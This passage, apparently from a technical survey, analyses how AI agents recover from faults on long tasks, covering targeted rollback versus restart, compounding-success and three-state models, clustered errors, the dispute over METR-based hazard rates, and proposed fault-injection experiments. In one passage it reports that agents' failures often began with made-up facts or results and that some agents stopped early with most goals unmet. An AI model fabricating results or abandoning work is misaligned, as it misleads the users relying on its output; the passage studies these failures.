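The email to the office managers is compensable because the agent can send them the correct Leeds figure. If an agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with what the user wants, no later action can fully satisfy the user. Zhai, Li and Wang prove this formally, but it follows almost directly from their definition of irreversible.

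They also simulated how the timing of a change affects the amount of completed work lost. The change was a new request from the user, not a fault, and a scripted program replaced the language model. The tasks had 12 to 15 steps, and the first compensable action came at step 9. One method, targeted rollback, went back only as far as the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicted with the new request. The other restarted the task. The table shows the average number of completed steps each method threw away. The simulation had 8,400 runs in total across all the methods tested.

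| When the request changed | Targeted rollback | Full restart |
|---|---|---|
| Before any compensable or irreversible action | 0 | 0 |
| Just after the first one | 0.49 | 5.33 |
| About 90% of the way through | 1.28 | 6.67 |
| After all of them | 2.10 | 7.67 |

By the last point, all the methods produced work of similar quality, between 2.89 and 3.11 on a five-point scale. Restarting no longer helped, because the effects of earlier actions remained.

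Wasted steps increase largely because the tasks are designed with the actions that have outside effects near the end. The increase illustrates why late changes can waste a lot of work, but it doesn't measure how much they waste for real agents. The user also announces the change, while an agent has to discover a silent fault itself.

Zhai and colleagues also compared the methods with a real model, DeepSeek-V3, but did not vary the timing in the same way. Over 1,008 runs, targeted rollback wasted an average of 0.78 steps and a full restart wasted 11.41, with similar quality scores (3.07 and 3.17). Simply continuing under the new request scored lower overall, at 2.78. But when the request only added to the task, continuing scored 3.63 and targeted rollback 3.60, so undoing earlier work had no clear benefit in those cases.

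Zhai and colleagues suggest postponing irreversible steps as one remedy. The agent in the travel-budget example could mail its draft to the office managers after the last check, at step 59, instead of mailing it at step 45. It could then still fully correct a wrong Leeds figure from step 10 or 30 up to that check, but the managers would have less time to comment.

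## What recovery by timing implies for success on longer tasks

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, including one it can't undo. How much this lowers success depends on how often the agent recovers, which may also change as tasks get longer. A short calculation shows why a depth curve measured on short tasks can lead to very different forecasts for long ones.

### Success with and without recovery

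In the simplest model, a task has N steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake makes the whole task fail. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is p^N. Wang and colleagues point out that with p = 0.99, this chance falls below one half at 69 steps. At 200 steps, it is 13%.

This model leaves out recovery. Suppose instead that a fault enters at each step with probability q, and that the agent recovers from a fault at step k with probability R(k). Step k then spoils the run with probability q(1 − R(k)). If faults are independent of one another, the chance of success is

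S(N) = the product, over k = 1 to N, of [1 − q(1 − R(k))].

R(k) should reflect only the harm the fault causes. If an agent finishes 90% of runs without the fault and 72% with it, R(k) is 72/90, or 80%. The table uses invented recovery rates and q = 0.02, so an agent makes two mistakes per 100 steps on average.

| Recovery from a fault at step k | Success in 100 steps | Success in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
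| None | 13% | 2% |
| 80% at every step | 67% | 45% |
| 80%, but none in the last 10 steps | 57% | 38% |
| 95% − 0.3k points (94.7% at step 1, 65% at step 100) | 67% | 24% |

If an agent recovers from 80% of faults throughout a run, each step has a 0.4% chance of spoiling it, and doubling the length of the task squares the success rate. If the agent can't recover from any faults in the last ten steps, its success rate falls to about 0.85 times what it would otherwise be, whether the task has 100 steps or 2,000. A step limit that leaves too little room to repair late faults has roughly this effect.

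Over 100 steps, the agent with gradually declining recovery still recovers from almost exactly 80% of faults on average, so the success rate on 100-step tasks alone can't be used to tell it apart from the agent with steady recovery. By step 200, its recovery has dropped to 35%, and its success rate is little more than half of what steady recovery would give.

### One depth curve, three forecasts

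A depth curve for the 100-step task would show the decline in recovery, but it wouldn't be enough to predict what happens at 200 steps, because that depends on why recovery declines. The next table extends the same falling curve in three ways.

| Cause of the decline | Recovery in a 200-step task | Success in 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps already taken, as when a long history confuses the agent | Keeps falling, to 35% at step 200 | 24% |
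| Share of the plan completed, as when the agent becomes committed to it | Falls from 95% to 65% over the whole task | 45% |
| Steps left in the run | Stays at 95% until step 100, then falls to 65% | 60% |

All three agents have the same depth curve on the shorter task, but their forecasts differ by a factor of 2.5 because the curve shows when recovery fell but not why. The last forecast also assumes the harness allows twice as many steps for the longer task.

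Agents could also recover more often from later faults, as they may have done in the short phone tasks of *AndroidFlux*, where early errors did more harm than late ones. If the recovery rate rose from 65% to 95% over the first 100 steps and then stayed at 95%, agents would succeed on 67% of 100-step tasks and 61% of 200-step tasks.

None of these versions covers a fault whose effects grow with the length of the task. A wrong figure at step 10 can spoil up to 90 later steps in a 100-step task and up to 190 in a 200-step task. The extra length makes no difference if the agent catches the error within a few steps. But if the error goes unnoticed until a final check, the longer task leaves far more to repair, so recovery from a fault at step 10 is lower. R then depends on both k and N, and an experimenter has to measure it in tasks of different lengths.

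In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that recovery changes with task length. They built 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses, such as a logistics firm and a factory, and made them longer by adding activities that depend on earlier results. They measured length by the number of tokens in the tool calls and results of a working solution, and grouped the tasks by length. The shortest group had at most 64,000 tokens per task, and the longest had between about 500,000 and a million.

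Five models attempted every task, and the errors studied were the agents' own. When a check rejected part of the work, the agent could try again, and Liu and colleagues counted a recovery if the same part passed within seven further checks. Recovery in this sense is closer to correcting an error than to finishing the task. The recovery rate was 87.9% in the shortest tasks and 73.0% in the longest. All five models recovered less often in the longest tasks than in the shortest, with a drop of 8.4 percentage points for Grok 4.6 and 22.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

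The share of failed checks that agents never fixed therefore rose from 12.1% to 27.0%. With the recovery rate from the shortest tasks, the formula would understate the losses from each fault in the longest tasks by more than half. These faults also came with an explicit rejection, so the study provides little evidence about silent ones.

Missing history explains only part of the difficulty. When the harness had removed an earlier result that agents needed, they passed the check on 77.2% of first attempts, compared with 84.5% when the result was still in view. After further attempts, the gap shrank to 1.9 points, though agents whose result had been removed needed twice as many extra checks. These agents could look up old results with their tools, which isn't always possible.

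Agents on long tasks also failed by stopping early, which the formula doesn't describe. Among failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer, 54.0% of those on the longest tasks ended with less than a quarter of the goals met and more than half of the tool calls unused, compared with 2.4% on the shortest tasks. Stopping early may also have lowered the recovery rate, since an agent that has stopped doesn't retry a failed check.

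### Errors that come in clusters

The formula assumes that one fault doesn't make another fault or a failed recovery more likely. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, tested part of this assumption on natural errors in 2,518 runs. A step was labeled wrong if the agent's decision led away from a solution and the agent could have known at the time that the decision was wrong. People checked the labels.

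| | Next step wrong after a correct step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Tasks in a computer terminal | 5.3% | 58.1% |

Errors are not independent. Some of the difference could arise because hard tasks and weak models produce errors throughout a run, even if no error causes the next. But Wang and colleagues cite an analysis by Lee (2026) of repeated runs with the same model and task. When one tool call left the usual successful path, the chance that the next call would also leave it rose by 22.7 percentage points. This could be because of self-conditioning or because the agent builds on a wrong result.

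Clustered errors can make success on long tasks more likely than p^N suggests. Suppose that in 1% of runs every step is wrong, and in the rest none is. Each step then has a 1% chance of error, but 99% of 100-step runs are flawless, compared with 37% if the errors were independent. An appendix to *Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that clustering makes success less likely. It shows that positively correlated errors make the number of failed steps vary more between runs, and infers that fewer runs will be free of errors. That inference doesn't hold in general, because more variation means more very bad runs but can also mean more perfect ones.

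The software figures show the same effect on a smaller scale. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong, about 4.8% of all steps are wrong in the long run. If errors occurred independently at that rate, 9% of 50-step runs would have no errors. When errors cluster, a run that starts without an error has a 3.0% chance of one at each step until the first mistake, so 22% of these runs have no errors.

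Clustered mistakes make recovery harder because the agent needs several correct steps to repair the first one. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task in 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The rate was 72% in software engineering and 19% in the terminal tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test can reveal an error that the agent overlooked, but they call the comparison between domains tentative.

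These percentages are not suitable values for R in the formula, because R refers to a single fault and they cover everything that happened after the first mistake, including later mistakes. The formula also doesn't account for gradual failures. In about 43% of the failed runs, annotators found no single decisive mistake.

Recovery from one fault can depend on earlier faults too. Duan and colleagues compared 613 pairs of errors within the same runs and found that agents that had repaired one error were better at repairing a later error of the same type. The evidence for a similar link between errors of different types was weak. An agent may learn from its first repair, or it may find that kind of error easy.

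Several unrelated faults can also contribute to the same failure. In 34 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a second, independent fault reached the final result, so correcting only the main one would not have been enough. In eight of those runs the second fault came from the harness.

### Clean, contaminated and failed runs

An agent can take a correct step after a wrong one without having recovered. If the agent in the travel-budget example accurately charts the wrong Leeds figure, the charting step is correct but the budget is still wrong. In about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs, Rahman and colleagues found nothing wrong with the last step when it was considered by itself.

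Wang and colleagues describe this with a model that has three states. A clean run has no uncorrected error, a contaminated run has one that the agent could still fix, and a failed run is beyond repair. At each step:

- a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q;
- a contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated;
- a failed run stays failed.

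With their illustrative values of q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, increasing r from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance that a run has not failed after 100 steps from about 0.1 to 0.6. But a run that ends contaminated delivers wrong work, so the chance of ending clean is closer to the success rate. The table gives this chance for the same values of q and b.

| Chance of repair per step (r) | Chance that the agent eventually repairs an error | Clean after 100 steps | Clean after 200 steps |
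|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 23% | 6% |
| 0.10 | 67% | 36% | 15% |
| 0.25 | 83% | 58% | 37% |

The second column is r/(r + b), the chance that the agent repairs an error before it becomes irreversible. It corresponds to R in the compounding formula, which gives 61% at 100 steps with R = 83% and q = 0.03, close to the 58% here. The three-state model's figure is lower mainly because repairs take time in that model. The chance of repair before the run ends is 69% for an error five steps from the end and 25% for an error one step from the end.

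The model treats new and old errors alike. In real runs, r may rise when a symptom appears and fall as more work depends on the error. SecondChance also suggests that many errors either can't be repaired at all or stay repairable to the end, which a single value of b doesn't capture.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a related model to recorded runs instead of choosing the probabilities by hand. Its chain has several intermediate states and two final ones, success and failure. The fitted chain can be used to estimate the chance of success under an untested step limit. The method also checks whether the chain fits the runs, which matters because a model that doesn't account for how long an error has been present may fit badly.

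Both models also depend on where faults enter. Wang and colleagues looked for the origin of the failure in their 95 runs, which mostly involved research questions. The errors occurred naturally, and the language model Claude annotated them. The median origin was 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. The most common origins were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%) and made-up facts or results (26%).

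If faults usually occur early, recovery from early faults matters most. With the gradual decline in recovery from 95% to 65% and an average of two faults per 100 steps, success rises from 67% to about 74% if, on average, one of the two occurs within the first 18 steps. This is because more of the faults occur while recovery is still likely. With the opposite curve, where early faults are the hardest to recover from, the same shift toward early faults would lower success.

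The 18% figure probably makes faults look earlier than they are, because Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure, and a fault can lengthen the rest of the run. In 88 of the runs, they compared the faults they recorded with the mistakes that human labelers judged decisive. The recorded fault came earlier in 37 runs and later in 11.

Other evidence on timing is mixed. In Zhao and colleagues' programming runs, failures typically began within the first few steps. In the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built from their runs, failed terminal runs had a median length of 24 steps, and the median first mistake came at step 7. Failed software runs had a similar median length of 23 steps, but the median first mistake came at step 14, past the midpoint.

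Agents also kept making new mistakes late in a run. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort mistakes into new ones and consequences of earlier ones. New mistakes made up 58% of the total in the first third of a run, 46% in the middle third and 39% in the last. They may not have become rarer, since their share would also fall if the number of consequences grew.

Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their data can't be used to estimate r. But 72% of those runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of that group nobody acted on it. So r could have been higher even if the agents had received no new information.

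Going back to a checkpoint would have helped less. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state from just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it. They didn't rerun the agents to test this.

### The dispute over the hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given that the run hasn't failed yet. In the compounding formula it is q(1 − R(k)). With steady recovery of 80%, the hazard is a constant 0.4% per step, while with the gradual decline it rises from 0.1% at the start to 1.3% at step 200. If researchers could estimate the hazard from ordinary success rates, they would learn something about recovery without injecting faults.

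METR, a research organisation, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It plots an agent's success rate against this time and reports the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, called the time horizon. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant hazard for each minute of human time explains METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one fewer parameter.

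Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That ratio is closer to a quarter, but Ord considered the difference within the margin of error.

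An agent can recover from most of its mistakes and still have a constant hazard, so the constant hazard isn't the indirect evidence of poor recovery that Ord took it to be. In the compounding formula, success rates depend only on the product q(1 − R). They therefore can't distinguish an agent that makes a mistake at 2% of steps and recovers from 80% of those mistakes from one that makes a mistake at 0.4% of steps and never recovers. Both have a hazard of 0.4% per step.

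In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, relies on a new analysis that fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

where t is the length of the task and s sets the scale. (Here k is the shape of the curve, no longer the step at which a fault enters.) If k is 1, the hazard is constant. Below 1 it falls as the task goes on, and above 1 it rises. The estimates were below 1 for every model, with most near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what the change means for an agent with a time horizon of one hour.

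| Length of the task | Success with a constant hazard (k = 1) | Success with a falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

Compared with a constant hazard, a falling hazard predicts more success on long tasks but less on tasks short enough to be done with high reliability. The constant-hazard curve predicts 99% success on tasks of up to 52 seconds, while the Weibull curve, whose hazard falls, predicts it only up to 3 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve but puts the 99% horizon about 20 times higher, so Ord regards such horizons as deeply uncertain.

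The average hazard in this kind of data can fall without the hazard falling during any single task, as Ord warned in a 2025 footnote. Suppose the hazard is constant in every task, at 5% per minute in half of them and 0.1% in the other half. The average hazard in the first minute is 2.6%. After an hour, few runs of the 5% tasks have survived, so the average among the remaining runs is 0.3%.

The business tasks of Liu and colleagues show how this could happen. With a constant hazard, doubling a task's length should square the success rate. Grok 4.6 completed 60.5% of the second-longest group of tasks. Tasks in the longest group were about twice as long, so the forecast for them is 37%, but Grok completed 52.4%. The other four models also did better than forecast. But the average covers very different businesses. On the longest tasks, Grok completed 83.3% in logistics, while no model completed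 any in research or manufacturing. Mixing such different tasks makes the average success rate fall more slowly with length than it would for tasks of one kind.

In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026), Ruiqi Zhao makes this argument exact by proving that a curve like METR's can't show that the hazard falls within tasks. In the proof, each task's difficulty multiplies its hazard. A curve with steepness β across tasks can then come from any within-task shape k that is at least β. If β is 0.8, the hazard within each task could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2). More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these cases, because they predict exactly the same success rates.

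Repeated runs of each task distinguish them. If the hazard within a task is constant, succeeding twice at the task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult task that is twice as long. If the hazard rises, doubling the length more than doubles the accumulated risk, so the equivalent task is less than twice as long. In general, it is 2^(1/k) times as long. The table applies this to tasks at the 50% horizon when β is 0.8.

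| Hazard within each task | One run succeeds | Two runs of the same task both succeed | Length at which one run is equally likely to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.8) | 50% | 33% | 2.4 times as long |
| Constant (k = 1) | 50% | 36% | Twice as long |
| Rising (k = 2) | 50% | 43% | 1.4 times as long |

A rising hazard can produce such a gently sloping curve only if tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, in which case two runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome.

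Zhao applied the method to two releases of METR's data. No model's 95% interval supported a falling hazard, and the intervals for the five strongest models in the older release pointed to a rising one. A value of 1/k below 1 means the hazard rises, and the estimate for GPT-5 was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. These estimates compare runs from different batches, because runs launched together might share a technical problem that makes their outcomes agree.

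The evidence for this is weaker in the newer release. Only five of its ten strongest models had enough runs in different batches, and three of them had intervals below 1. When Zhao used only tasks whose human completion times were measured rather than estimated, none of the ten models had an interval below 1.

These conclusions rest on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. The most important for recovery is that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a two-hour task. Ord's first reading and the later one both depend on this assumption. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so a value of k above 1 might mean that mistakes build up during a run, or that tasks which take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for agents from the first step.

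### What injected faults could add

Zhao suggests running the same task to several end points, many times each, and injecting errors. The travel-budget task would suit this well. One version could end when the agent completes the workbook (step 29), another when it finishes the proposal (step 54), and the last when it has sent everything off (step 60). Fault-free runs of all three would show how the hazard changes within one task, without comparing different tasks or assuming anything about human time.

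The experimenter could then enter the wrong Leeds figure at step 10 in each version. If the agent recovers less often in the longer versions, the extra work that depends on the figure is a likely reason, provided that every version leaves the same number of spare steps for repairs. To measure the effect of timing, the experimenter could use a single version and enter the wrong figure at step 10 in some runs and at step 25 in others.

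To separate self-conditioning from failed recovery, the harness could repair the workbook partway through some runs and notify the agent, but leave the mistake in the history. If agents make more new mistakes in these runs than in runs that never had the fault, the record of the error is doing harm even after the repair. Comparing the repaired runs with unrepaired ones would show how much harm the wrong figure adds.

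Runs with two unrelated faults would test whether recoveries are independent. If they are, an agent that recovers from each fault 80% of the time when it occurs alone should recover from both 64% of the time. A much lower rate would mean that the compounding formula overestimates success on long tasks, where several faults per run are normal.

Injection can't be used to measure how often faults occur, because the experimenter sets the rate. Estimating q requires natural runs with labelled errors, like those of Rahman and colleagues. If injected errors are easier to notice than natural ones, the measured recovery rate R may also be wrong for natural errors, so it would be better to replay mistakes agents made themselves. With q from natural runs and R from replayed errors in 100-step tasks, a researcher could forecast success at 200 steps and then run the longer tasks to check the forecast.
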